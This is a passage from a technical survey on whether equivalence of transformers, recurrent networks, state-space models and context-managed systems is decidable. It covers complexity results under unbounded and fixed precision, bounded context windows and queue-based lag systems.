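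All the attention scores in this construction are equal, so softmax and average-hard attention give the same weights, and the proof covers both. The scratchpad simulations with fixed weights needed either hard attention or rescaled softmax scores, but this construction uses ordinary softmax attention and ReLU layers. Equivalence is therefore undecidable for ordinary softmax encoders, even though they read their input only once. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues note that log precision is again enough. A single layer of average-hard attention is too weak, because it can check only linear conditions on the counts, for which emptiness is decidable.

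If xy and z differ by 1, the two results differ by only 1/n², which is one millionth for a text of 1,000 tokens. This agrees with Qiao and colleagues' finding that a single token has little influence on a softmax transformer when the input is long enough. The proof therefore shows that no algorithm can decide whether two of these encoders accept the same strings, but it leaves open whether an algorithm could decide if their scores agree within a fixed tolerance.

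Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also tested whether training can produce nonlinear counting. They trained softmax encoders on strings of up to 500 letters to recognise when the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on new strings of these lengths and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. For large k, this is weak evidence of multiplication. When k = 5, the answer is "yes" for every string of up to 1,000 letters with at least four a's, because 4⁵ is 1,024, so a model can succeed by recognising very small numbers of a's. In a harder task, the models had to decide whether the number of c's equalled a product of powers of the numbers of a's and b's. Accuracy was again 99% at the training lengths, but fell to 85% on longer strings for one of the five products.

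### Linear comparisons are enough

Equivalence can be undecidable without multiplication inside the model if the model can use the order of the letters. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves this for C-RASP, a small programming language for describing transformers. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that satisfy some condition, and compares sums of such counts. It can multiply a count by a constant, but not by another count.

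The input therefore has to show how a product arises. For 2 · 3 = 6, a suitable string is

xx zzyz′z′y′ zzyz′z′y′ zzyz′z′y′,

where y′ and z′ are additional letters and the spaces are only for readability. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of z′'s equals the number of x's. At every y′, it checks that there have been equally many z's and z′'s. Each of the three blocks must then contain exactly two z's, which makes six in total. To check a whole system of equations, the program reads one such string per equation and compares the counts of each unknown between them. By Hilbert's tenth problem, emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP programs, even for those that nest their counts only two deep.

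Yang and colleagues then transfer the result to two-layer transformers, using an earlier proof that C-RASP programs accept the same languages as a certain class of transformers. These transformers use a fixed number of bits outside attention, while the number of bits inside attention grows with log n. Rounding most of the network to a fixed precision therefore does not make equivalence decidable, as long as attention can count over the whole input.

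### Why weak models are enough

Models of this kind can compute very little on their own. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer with log precision and no scratchpad can compute only functions in a small class called uniform TC⁰. The class consists of what circuits of threshold gates can compute under three conditions:

- Each gate outputs 1 if at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1.
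- The number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length, while the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length.
- An algorithm that needs only logarithmic memory can construct the circuit for each input length ("uniform").

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a scratchpad in TC⁰. P contains uniform TC⁰, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger. If they are right, no log-precision transformer can decide in a single pass, for inputs of every length, whether a set of simple if–then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent, although an ordinary program can do so quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers that don't reread their own output are not Turing-complete in practice.

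Their bound is compatible with undecidable equivalence because checking the record of a run is much easier than carrying out the run. A machine needs the result of step 999 to carry out step 1,000, and a circuit of fixed depth cannot compute such a long chain of steps. A model can check a record by comparing each step with its neighbours and with some running totals. It can do this for all steps at once, so a few layers are enough for records of any length.

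A transformer with a scratchpad has to write the record itself, whereas a single-pass model receives it as input. The emptiness problem covers all strings, including every possible record, however long. The problem is hard because there are infinitely many inputs to search, even though each one is easy for the model to process.

### What a guarantee of halting provides

All the models above halt on every input, in time at most polynomial in the input's length. Running a model therefore always shows whether it accepts a given string, but neither guarantee makes equivalence decidable. A time limit bounds the work on each string, but it doesn't bound the length of the shortest input on which two models differ.

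*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that, for any class of models whose output on each string is computable, equivalence is decidable if and only if a computable function of the models' size bounds the length of the shortest distinguishing input. Given such a bound, one can decide equivalence by testing every input up to that length. Conversely, if an algorithm decides equivalence, one can compute a bound for any given size. There are finitely many pairs of models of that size, so one can discard the equivalent pairs, search for a distinguishing input for each of the others, and take the greatest length found.

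For C-RASP programs and the corresponding transformers, no computable bound exists. Yang and colleagues apply this result to a learner that knows the maximum size of the target program and sees the correct verdict on every string up to some length. No algorithm can calculate from the maximum size how long the strings must be for the examples to determine the target's behaviour on all longer strings. They suggest this as one reason why trained transformers often fail on inputs much longer than their training examples. However, the argument concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, so it does not show that any particular failure has this cause.

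Practical safety questions can be undecidable for the same reason. One example, from Alsmann and Lange, is whether a model rejects every input that contains a suspicious symbol. No algorithm can always answer this, because we can change V to accept a record only if the suspicious symbol comes first. The answer is then "yes" exactly when M never halts.

Particular models can still be easy to compare. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can prove some pairs of C-RASP programs equivalent.

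## Fixed numerical precision

Equivalence can be undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the input length. Ordinary hardware, however, stores every number in the same number of bits, such as 16 or 32, regardless of input length. With fixed precision, equivalence is decidable for recurrent networks, state-space models and several kinds of transformer, although deciding it can take an enormous amount of time and memory.

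### Recurrent networks as finite automata

If the hidden state of a recurrent network has D values of k bits each, it is a string of kD bits, so the network has at most 2ᵏᴰ different states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) conclude in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that such a network is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. For example, 128 units of 16 bits each hold 2,048 bits, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, a number with 617 digits.

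The argument holds for any update rule, including those with sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent units, for which Marzouk and de la Higuera left the question open when precision is unlimited. The argument also applies when the network computes for many steps between symbols. If it takes more than 2ᵏᴰ steps without reading a symbol, it has repeated a state and will run forever, so one can always tell whether it will answer.

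An algorithm can decide whether two such networks are equivalent by exploring the pairs of states that they reach on the same input:

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. Compare the two networks' outputs in each new pair. If they differ, stop. The symbols that led to this pair form a distinguishing input.
3. Otherwise, compute the next pair for each symbol of the alphabet, and add it to the list if it is new.
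4. If no new pairs are left, the networks are equivalent.

The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs. It finds any difference that exists because every string leads to one of the pairs on the list.

In one example, two networks read strings of a's. The first has one 2-bit unit, which starts at 0 and adds 1 for each a, and it accepts if the value is even. The second has one 1-bit unit, which starts at 0 and flips for each a, and it accepts if the value is 0. If the 2-bit unit wraps around from 3 to 0, the search finds the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) and then returns to (0, 0). The outputs agree in all four pairs, so the networks agree on every string. If the 2-bit unit instead stays at 3, its highest value, the fourth a leads to the pair (3, 0). The first network rejects and the second accepts, so aaaa is a distinguishing input.

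The number of states also limits how long the shortest distinguishing input can be. If one network has m states and the other has n, all m + n states can be sorted into groups, with two states in the same group if no string of up to i symbols leads from them to different outputs. Raising i by 1 can only split groups. If it splits none, no later increase will, because each new grouping depends only on the one before it. There are at least two groups at the start (unless all outputs are the same) and at most m + n at the end, so at most m + n − 2 increases can split anything. Two inequivalent networks therefore differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. In the example this gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, the length of aaaa. For two networks that each have 128 16-bit units, the limit is 2²⁰⁴⁹ − 2 symbols, which is far beyond any possible test. With unlimited precision, there is no computable limit.

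The search can compare accepted strings, next-token probabilities or the most likely next token. It can also decide whether next-token probabilities agree within a tolerance ε, if step 2 looks for a difference of at least ε. Whole-string probabilities need a different algorithm, because two models can give a string the same probability through different next-token probabilities. Chen and colleagues cite one for deterministic weighted automata that takes time proportional to s(m + n)³, where s is the alphabet size. Some comparisons remain hard even at low precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that deciding whether whole-string probabilities agree within a tolerance up to a given length is NP-hard, and this result still holds for a network with two bits per value.

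### Why polynomial memory is enough

Equivalence can be decided without storing the full list of up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pairs, which no computer could hold. An algorithm that guessed a distinguishing input one symbol at a time would have to store only the current pair of states and the number of symbols so far. For the two 128-unit networks, the pair takes 4,096 bits and the count 2,049, less than a kilobyte together.

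Savitch's theorem shows how a real algorithm can replace lucky guesses with an exhaustive search that uses moderately more memory. To check whether one pair leads to another within 2ᵗ steps, the algorithm tries every possible pair as the midpoint and checks whether each half of the route takes at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps. It checks each half in the same way and reuses the memory of the first check for the second, so at any moment it stores about one pair for each level of halving. With 2,049 levels and 4,096 bits per level, this comes to roughly one megabyte. However, the search would take impractically long because each level tries up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ midpoints.

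Equivalence of fixed-precision recurrent networks is therefore in PSPACE. The general problem is also PSPACE-hard. One network can run many small automata in parallel and accept only if all of them accept, and deciding whether a collection of automata all accept some common string is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

### State-space models and the notation for the bit width

A state-space model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per value has Ldb bits of state. Alsmann and Lange prove that if such a model accepts any string, it accepts one with at most 2²ᴸᵈᵇ symbols. On any longer accepted string, the model passes through the same complete state twice, and deleting the symbols in between leaves a shorter string that it also accepts. Guessing a string symbol by symbol therefore decides emptiness (whether the model accepts no strings). Running two models on the same guessed string decides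 equivalence in the same way.

The complexity class depends on how b is written. If b is constant or written in unary, Ldb is polynomial in the length of the description, and the problem is in PSPACE. If b is written in binary, Ldb can be exponential in that length. Alsmann and Lange place this version in EXPSPACE and leave open whether it needs exponential memory. The PSPACE result is the relevant one in practice, since actual number formats have at most a few dozen bits.

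For diagonal models, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness is PSPACE-complete with as few as six bits per value. Equivalence is too, since one can test emptiness by comparing a model with one that rejects everything. Their proof translates formulas of linear temporal logic, which are statements about positions in a string, into models. For instance, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on are those in which the last letter is b, every b comes directly after an a, and every a except one at the start comes directly after a b. The logic also has operators such as "φ since ψ", which is true if ψ held at some earlier point and φ has held ever since. Deciding whether any string satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete.

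For each part of the formula, the model has one or two layers that compute whether that part is true at each position. For "φ since ψ", one entry of the state becomes 1 when ψ holds. At other positions, the model multiplies the entry by 1 if φ holds and by 0 if it does not. (Alsmann and Lange use a version of the logic that looks forward, so their model reads the string in reverse.) The multiplier must therefore depend on the current input. Time-invariant models do not allow this, and for them Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness. They do not know whether such models are easier to check.

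### Transformers with fixed-width arithmetic

A transformer can still attend to n vectors after n tokens, so it has no state of fixed size and the state-counting argument does not apply directly. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange nevertheless prove that emptiness is decidable for fixed-precision encoders whose position encodings repeat with some period p. They show that one can delete a segment from a long enough accepted string without changing the result. The segment's length is a multiple of p, so the tokens after it keep the same position encodings, and because attention has fixed width, the deletion does not change its output.

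By this argument, if an encoder accepts any string at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess such a string and run the encoder on it, so deciding whether an encoder accepts some string is in NEXPTIME. This holds for both softmax and hard attention. Deciding whether two encoders give different outputs on some input is also in NEXPTIME, because one larger encoder can run both and compare their outputs.

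Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem remains decidable with arbitrary position encodings, because a b-bit position number either wraps around or stops increasing after at most 2ᵇ tokens. They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. Their proof uses hard attention, and they leave the softmax case open.

### A transformer that checks a counter

Bergsträßer and colleagues find that equivalence is even harder to decide for unique-hard-attention transformers, whose attention is better at using the order of the tokens. Each head copies the vector from the single position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost position. A mask may restrict a head to earlier or later positions. The model has no position encodings, and it accepts a string if a weighted sum of the entries in its last vector is positive.

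With an earlier-positions mask and rightmost tie-breaking, a head can find the most recent token of a given kind. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this ability to check a binary counter. In their example with four binary digits, the model accepts only strings of the form

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

in which the counter runs from 0 to 15 and only the pairs ab, ba, bc and cb may occur as neighbouring letters. The checks work as follows:

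- At each #, the model collects the four digits before it. One head copies the latest digit. In the next layer, a head goes back to that digit and copies the one before it, which the model has already recorded there. Two more layers supply the remaining digits.
- Another head goes from each # to the previous # and compares the two numbers. The second is one more than the first if some digit changes from 0 to 1, all the digits to its right change from 1 to 0, and all those to its left stay the same. In the step from 0011 to 0100, the second digit from the left changes to 1, the two after it change to 0, and the first stays 0.
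- At each letter, a head goes to the previous letter and checks that the pair is allowed.
- The model also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111.

The shortest string that the model accepts has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With N digits instead of four, the model's size is polynomial in N, but the shortest accepted string has 2ᴺ(N + 2) symbols. For N = 20, that is about 23 million.

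### From the counter to a tiling

To prove that emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard, Bergsträßer and colleagues replace the letters with tiles that have a number on each of their four edges. The problem is to decide whether tiles from a given set can fill a rectangle with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows, so that touching edges match, all the outer edges are 0, and the last tile is a specified one. As in the tiling for transformer encoders, each row can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment. Here the tape has 2ᴺ squares, so the tiling problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

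The input lists the tiles row by row, and each tile comes after its column number. With N = 2, it begins

00t₁# 01t₂# 10t₃# 11t₄# 00t₅# 01t₆# …

where the spaces are only for readability. The counter returns to 00 at the start of each row. To check horizontal neighbours, a head goes to the previous tile, as before. To check vertical ones, a head has to find the tile in the same column of the previous row. It gives each earlier # one point for every digit of the column number that matches its own. For t₆ in column 01, the # after t₂ gets two points and every other earlier one gets at most one. In the third row, the column-01 blocks of both earlier rows get two points, and rightmost tie-breaking selects the more recent.

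The transformer accepts exactly the strings that describe a correct tiling, and its size is polynomial in N and the number of tile types. Deciding whether it is equivalent to a model that rejects every string is therefore as hard as the tiling problem.

The same construction produces extremely long distinguishing inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues take a Turing machine that counts in binary on 2ⁿ squares, from all zeros to all ones, and then accepts. The length of the machine's description is polynomial in n, but the machine runs for at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Each step needs its own row of tiles, so the shortest string that the corresponding transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows. This lower bound is more than four billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10.

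If a finite automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states. An automaton equivalent to this transformer therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is doubly exponential in n. A fixed-precision recurrent network with kD bits of state has at most 2ᵏᴰ states, so an equivalent network needs more than 2ⁿ bits. For n = 20, this is about a million bits, or 65,536 units at 16 bits each. Bergsträßer and colleagues call transformers "succinct" because a small one can replace such a large automaton or recurrent network. This is a disadvantage for equivalence checking, since converting a transformer into an automaton can produce one too large to write down.

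### The upper bound from temporal logic

Exponential memory is also enough to decide equivalence. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this by translating each transformer into a formula of temporal logic.

They first show that the numbers inside a unique-hard-attention transformer need only a polynomial number of bits, even if its weights are arbitrary rational numbers and its arithmetic is exact. Each head copies one vector unchanged, so no layer averages over the input. The attention scores can need more bits, but the model uses them only to rank positions and does not pass them on. By contrast, averaging attention produces fractions such as 1/n for an input of length n, which need more bits as n grows.

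Each layer can therefore output only finitely many different vectors, at most exponentially many in the size of the transformer. For every layer and every possible vector v, the translation produces a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the layer outputs v.

Before the first layer, the formula only has to list the letters whose vector is v. For a head that attends to earlier positions and breaks ties to the right, suppose that the current position has the vector u. The head selects a vector a if two things are true:

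- a occurred at some earlier position, and no position before that one had a higher score.
- Every position since then has had a lower score.

The "since" operator expresses both conditions in one formula. The formula for v combines such formulas for every pair of u and a from which the layer computes v. After the last layer, the translation joins the formulas for all vectors that lead the model to accept.

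A fixed-precision transformer can be translated into a formula whose length is exponential in the size of the transformer, whereas an earlier translation was doubly exponential. To compare two transformers, we can translate both and check whether any string satisfies one formula but not the other. This check takes memory polynomial in the length of the formulas, and so exponential in the size of the transformers.

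Equivalence of unique-hard-attention transformers is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. Unlike an NP-hardness result, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because EXPSPACE strictly contains PSPACE, which contains P.

### Softmax attention and cheaper classes

The hardness proof depends on finding the most recent matching token, so it matters whether softmax attention can do this. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that tie-breaking makes a large difference. The paper considers fixed-precision transformers without position encodings whose heads attend only to earlier positions. With rightmost tie-breaking, a head can read the previous token by treating all earlier tokens as tied. With leftmost tie-breaking, the same rule always returns the first token of the text, and no other rule makes the previous token available at every position.

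Jerad and colleagues combine their analysis with a result by Li and Cotterell and find that softmax transformers of this kind recognise the same languages as transformers with leftmost tie-breaking. These are the languages definable in temporal logic with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position". They suggest that this is why trained transformers have trouble with tasks that require returning the most recently stored symbol, and that position encodings that favour recent tokens help because they imitate rightmost tie-breaking.

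Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound for the leftmost class. For these transformers, their translation produces formulas whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position", and deciding whether any string satisfies such a formula is NP-complete. Because the formulas are exponentially long, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is in NEXPTIME, as is deciding whether some input distinguishes two of them. The same holds for the mirror-image class, in which heads attend only to later positions and break ties to the right.

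Neither complexity result extends automatically to softmax models. Jerad and colleagues compare which languages the models recognise, and a softmax transformer might be much smaller or larger than a leftmost transformer that recognises the same language. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work. The NEXPTIME bound of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange does cover softmax, but for encoders in which every position attends to the whole input.

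### What fixed precision takes away

With fixed precision, a recurrent network can recognise only regular languages, which are those that finite automata recognise. Unique-hard-attention transformers recognise only the star-free languages, a smaller class. One can define these by combining finite sets of strings through union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Strings with any number of a's followed by any number of b's form a star-free language, but strings of a's of even length do not. A recurrent network needs just one bit for the second language, while no unique-hard-attention transformer of any size can recognise it without position encodings. (An encoding that alternates between 0 and 1 would make it easy.)

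| Fixed-precision model | Languages it can recognise | A language it cannot recognise | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | all regular languages | as many a's as b's | PSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention, any masks and tie-breaking | star-free languages | an even number of a's and nothing else | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention, earlier positions and leftmost ties only | part of the star-free languages | ab, abab, ababab, … | distinguishing input in NEXPTIME |

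The transformers in the second row recognise fewer languages than recurrent networks, but deciding whether two of them are equivalent is harder. The difficulty depends on how much behaviour a short description can produce, and a class of models that recognises fewer languages can still represent them very compactly. Restricting what a model can compute therefore doesn't necessarily make equivalence easier to check.

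### Rounding and the order of addition

Fixed precision also makes it less clear which function a set of weights computes. One common 16-bit format has 11 bits of precision, so it cannot represent 2,049 and rounds 2,048 + 1 to 2,048. As a result, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. If a network accepts when this sum exceeds 2,049, its answer depends on the order in which the processor adds the numbers.

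The effect can be much larger in an attention head that adds up values over a long text. If it adds 4,096 ones from left to right, the total stops at 2,048. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 4,096. Two machines with the same weights can therefore accept different strings.

Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore limit their claim about fixed-precision arithmetic to a fixed, deterministic order of evaluation. If that order changes, any proof step that rearranges a sum must be checked again. Likewise, a proof that two networks are equivalent on one kind of processor may not hold on another. An equivalence checker has to reproduce the rounding, order of operations and overflow handling of the hardware that will run the models. Overflow handling determined the result in the earlier example with the 2-bit unit.

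Some parallel hardware may not perform operations in the same order every time, so the same input can lead to several states. The pair search still works for recurrent networks if step 3 adds the pairs that result from every possible order. There are finitely many orders for a fixed number of units. If no reachable pair has different outputs, the two networks agree whatever the order. By this strict standard, a network may not be equivalent to itself, because different orders can produce different outputs from the same input.

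### Fixed precision with growing memory

A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton only if the number of values it stores is also fixed. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) constructs a network of 54 fixed-precision units with two stacks that can grow without limit, and proves that it can simulate any Turing machine.

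As in the network with unlimited precision, there is a stack for each side of the tape, but here the symbols are grouped into blocks of up to p. The network contains only the block nearest the head, stored as the digits of one unit, and the stack holds the rest. If p = 3 and there are eight symbols on one side, the nearest two are in the network and the other six form two blocks on the stack. A separate unit counts the symbols in the current block. The network pushes this block onto the stack if another symbol arrives when the block is full, and pops the next block when the current one runs out. No unit holds more than p symbols, and p = 2 is enough. Three steps of the network simulate one step of the machine.

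The weights can be computed from the machine's transition table, so this simulation is effective, and equivalence is undecidable for fixed-precision networks with two such stacks. If the whole memory must fit inside the network, Chung and Siegelmann's construction needs a number of units proportional to the tape length divided by p, so a network with a fixed number of units can simulate only machines with a limited tape. Allowing the network to add units as it runs makes it Turing-complete again.

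The same distinction applies to external tools. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed-precision model that sends commands to a tool and receives replies. If the tool has a finite number |M| of possible memory states, a model without the tool can produce the same outputs by using about log₂|M| extra bits to store the tool's state. The combined system is therefore still a finite automaton, and the pair search applies to it. If the tool is an unlimited tape with commands to read, write and move, the system is Turing-complete.

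A tool with little memory is safe in this sense only if it also processes its input like a finite automaton, one symbol at a time. Zubić and colleagues point out that a tool with a single bit of memory could otherwise use that bit to record whether its input belongs to an arbitrary language, even an undecidable one.

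## Bounded inputs and bounded context windows

Language models in use have a context window of limited length, and their equivalence is decidable if no input may be longer than the window. Many systems accept longer inputs, however, and use a context manager, a procedure that chooses which tokens enter the window at each step. Equivalence of such systems can be undecidable even if the model reads only two tokens at a time.

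### A limit on input length

If inputs can have at most n tokens, there are finitely many of them. If two models also always halt, and an algorithm can compute and compare their outputs exactly, then their equivalence is decidable even with unlimited precision, because the algorithm can run both models on every input and look for a difference.

Bounding the input length makes equivalence decidable only if the models are guaranteed to halt. A transformer with an unlimited scratchpad can ignore its input, simulate a Turing machine M on a fixed string x, and answer "yes" if M halts. This transformer is equivalent to a model that always answers "yes" if M halts on x, and not otherwise, so equivalence is undecidable even if only one input is allowed. Limiting the length of the whole text, including the scratchpad, removes this difficulty.

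Trying every input is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of up to 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A better algorithm might not need to try each text separately, so the difficulty of the problem depends on how much work the best algorithm needs.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange analyse the complexity of bounded satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder accepts any string of at most n tokens. An accepted string is a certificate, because running the model on it takes polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP if n is written in unary. If n is written in binary, the string can be exponentially longer than the description of n, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. For hard-attention encoders that can check a tiling, the problem is also complete for these classes, because deciding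 whether a tiling of bounded size exists is already NP-complete when the bound is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is in binary.

The corresponding results for equivalence follow by a short derivation. An input of at most n tokens on which two encoders differ is a certificate of inequivalence, so equivalence up to length n is in coNP when n is written in unary and in coNEXPTIME (the class of complements of NEXPTIME problems) when n is written in binary. Equivalence is also complete for these classes, by the usual comparison with an encoder that rejects every input.

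Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's hardness proofs require hard attention, but a simpler argument covers ordinary softmax when n is written in unary. Take a logical formula with v variables, and let a string contain the letter p if the variable p is true. For the formula "p or q, and not both", the model must check that the counts of the letters p and q satisfy p + q ≥ 1 and p + q ≤ 1. It also checks that no letter occurs twice. One layer that attends equally to all tokens gives each count divided by the text length, and the end marker gives 1 divided by the text length. A ReLU network can then test all the inequalities. The model accepts some string of at most v letters exactly when the formula has a solution, so equivalence up to a given length is coNP-hard even for one-layer softmax encoders. At these lengths, any violation is at least 1/(v + 1), which the network can magnify to a difference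 of 1 in the output. Deciding agreement within a tolerance is therefore also coNP-hard.

Alsmann and Lange prove similar results for state-space models. When n is written in unary, satisfiability is NP-complete for both time-invariant and diagonal models, so equivalence is coNP-complete. When n is written in binary, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME for both. They prove PSPACE-hardness for diagonal models but only NP-hardness for time-invariant ones.

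The unary results are more relevant to current models, since it is easy to store a million-token text and run a model on it. But no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every pair of models whether they differ on some text of limited length, unless P = NP.

### Real-valued inputs and exact exponentials

Feed-forward networks usually take lists of real numbers, so even inputs of fixed length form an infinite set. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* showed that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance of each other is coNP-complete. Deciding whether the outputs are exactly equal is also coNP-complete. Once we fix which ReLU units output zero, both networks are linear, and linear programming can find in polynomial time whether they differ anywhere in the region where this pattern occurs. A pattern for which they differ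 is therefore a certificate of inequivalence. The problem is coNP-hard because one can turn a formula into a ReLU network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution.

This method does not work for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent or softmax in exact arithmetic, because all three use the exponential function. The claim that two such networks agree on all real inputs is a statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication, comparison and exponentials. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every such statement that has no exponentials, and asked whether there is one for statements that have them. A positive answer to this question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, would give an algorithm for equivalence. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is positive if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns the algebraic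 relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true.

Exact exponentials also matter for transformers, even though their inputs are discrete tokens. With several layers of softmax attention, an output can contain exponentials of exponentials. Computing two such numbers to more and more digits will reveal any difference but can never confirm that they are equal. Even comparing two models exactly on a single input may therefore require solving part of Tarski's problem. With fixed precision, every output is a finite string of bits, so two outputs can be compared directly.

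### A fixed window inside a larger system

Suppose now that inputs may have any length, but the model can read only N tokens at a time. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a system by three components (T, D, C):

- T is a transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens.
- D is a rule for choosing the next token from T's probabilities, such as taking the most likely one.
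- C is the context manager. At each step it fills the window from the text it has stored, and it updates this text after T and D have produced a new token.

The definition puts no limit on what C can do. If C can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever T is. Cui and colleagues therefore focus on simple managers, which keep tokens in a structure such as a queue, store a constant amount of other information, and perform only fixed operations such as removing a token from the front.

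### Summarizing the past

Several coding assistants have a command that replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' model of this method, the manager waits until the stored text has at least N − 1 tokens. It then gives the transformer the first N − 1 tokens and an instruction to summarize them, and replaces them with the summary, which for simplicity is a single token.

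For example, a system with N = 4 can determine whether the text a b a a b contains an odd number of a's. The transformer first replaces a b a with a token E for "even". The stored text is now E a b, which the transformer replaces with O for "odd". Only one token remains, so the transformer gives its answer.

The system retains only the text currently in its window. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory can simulate the system, so it can recognise only regular languages. It cannot check, for inputs of arbitrary length, whether the two halves of a text are the same, whether a text is a palindrome, or whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct.

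Equivalence of two summarizing systems is therefore decidable by the same search through pairs of states used for fixed-precision recurrent networks. A window of N = 1,000 tokens, each with 100,000 possible values, takes only about two kilobytes to store, but it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

A simpler manager discards the oldest tokens and always gives the model the latest N. This also needs only constant memory. If two systems use this manager with the same N, any difference between them appears on some input of at most N tokens, because the manager discards everything before the last N tokens of a longer input.

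### Appending to a queue

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, study a manager that keeps every token until the model has read it. The window covers the first N tokens of the stored text. The system adds each new token to the end of the text and then deletes the first token, which moves the window forward by one. In ordinary text generation, by contrast, the new token directly follows the tokens in the window. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may seem peculiar for a model trained to continue a text. The procedure makes the system a lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

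The stored text acts as a ring of tokens that rotates past the window. The ring can represent a Turing machine's tape if one token carries a mark for the position of the head. A window of two tokens is enough to move this mark. To move it one place to the left, the system copies the first token in the window to the end of the text, and adds the mark to the copy if the second token has it. When the marked token comes first, the system copies it without the mark.

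| Step | Window | Token added | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b c* d |
| 1 | a b | a | b c* d a |
| 2 | b c* | b* | c* d a b* |
| 3 | c* d | c | d a b* c |

The mark has moved from c to b. Moving it right is much harder because the system rewrites each token based on its right-hand neighbour, so information travels only to the left. A mark can reach the square on its right only by going almost all the way round the ring, and the signal to stop has to go round as well. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with two extra marks that move at different speeds. The slower one stays on that square until the signal arrives. On a text of n tokens, a move to the left takes 2n steps, while a move to the right takes about n³, or about a billion when n is 1,000.

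Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never grows. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that these systems can simulate every linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer can carry out the rules, because one layer of softmax attention is enough to compute any function of two tokens. If the tokens differ, one head gives the first a weight of about 0.73 and the second 0.27, and another head reverses these weights. The feed-forward layer recovers both tokens from the two mixtures, using a ReLU unit for each possible pair, and the output weights map each unit to the right next token. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any such system by storing its text, so these systems have exactly the power of Turing machines with memory proportional to the input length.

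Undecidability follows by a short derivation, although neither paper draws this conclusion. The machine in the clock construction simulates one step of another machine for each symbol of its input. Each step reaches at most one new square of tape, so linear memory is enough. Emptiness is therefore undecidable even for deterministic linear-space machines. An algorithm can compute the lag system's rules from such a machine's table, and the transformer's weights from those rules, so emptiness is undecidable for these lag systems and transformers too.

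Equivalence is thus undecidable for transformers with fixed precision and a window of two tokens if the manager keeps the text in a queue. One can still decide whether such a system ever answers on a given input, because its text has a constant length and must repeat if the system runs long enough.

### Letting the memory grow

The system becomes Turing-complete if the model can add two tokens at a step instead of one, because the text can then grow and the simulated tape is no longer limited to the length of the input. Cui and colleagues point out that the model can still produce one token at a time if its window has room for a third token. The manager calls the model twice on the same pair of tokens, with a different control token each time, and appends both results.

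Schuurmans and colleagues also tested whether an existing model could apply the rules. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly when it always chose the most likely token. They conclude that the model, used in this way, is a general-purpose computer.

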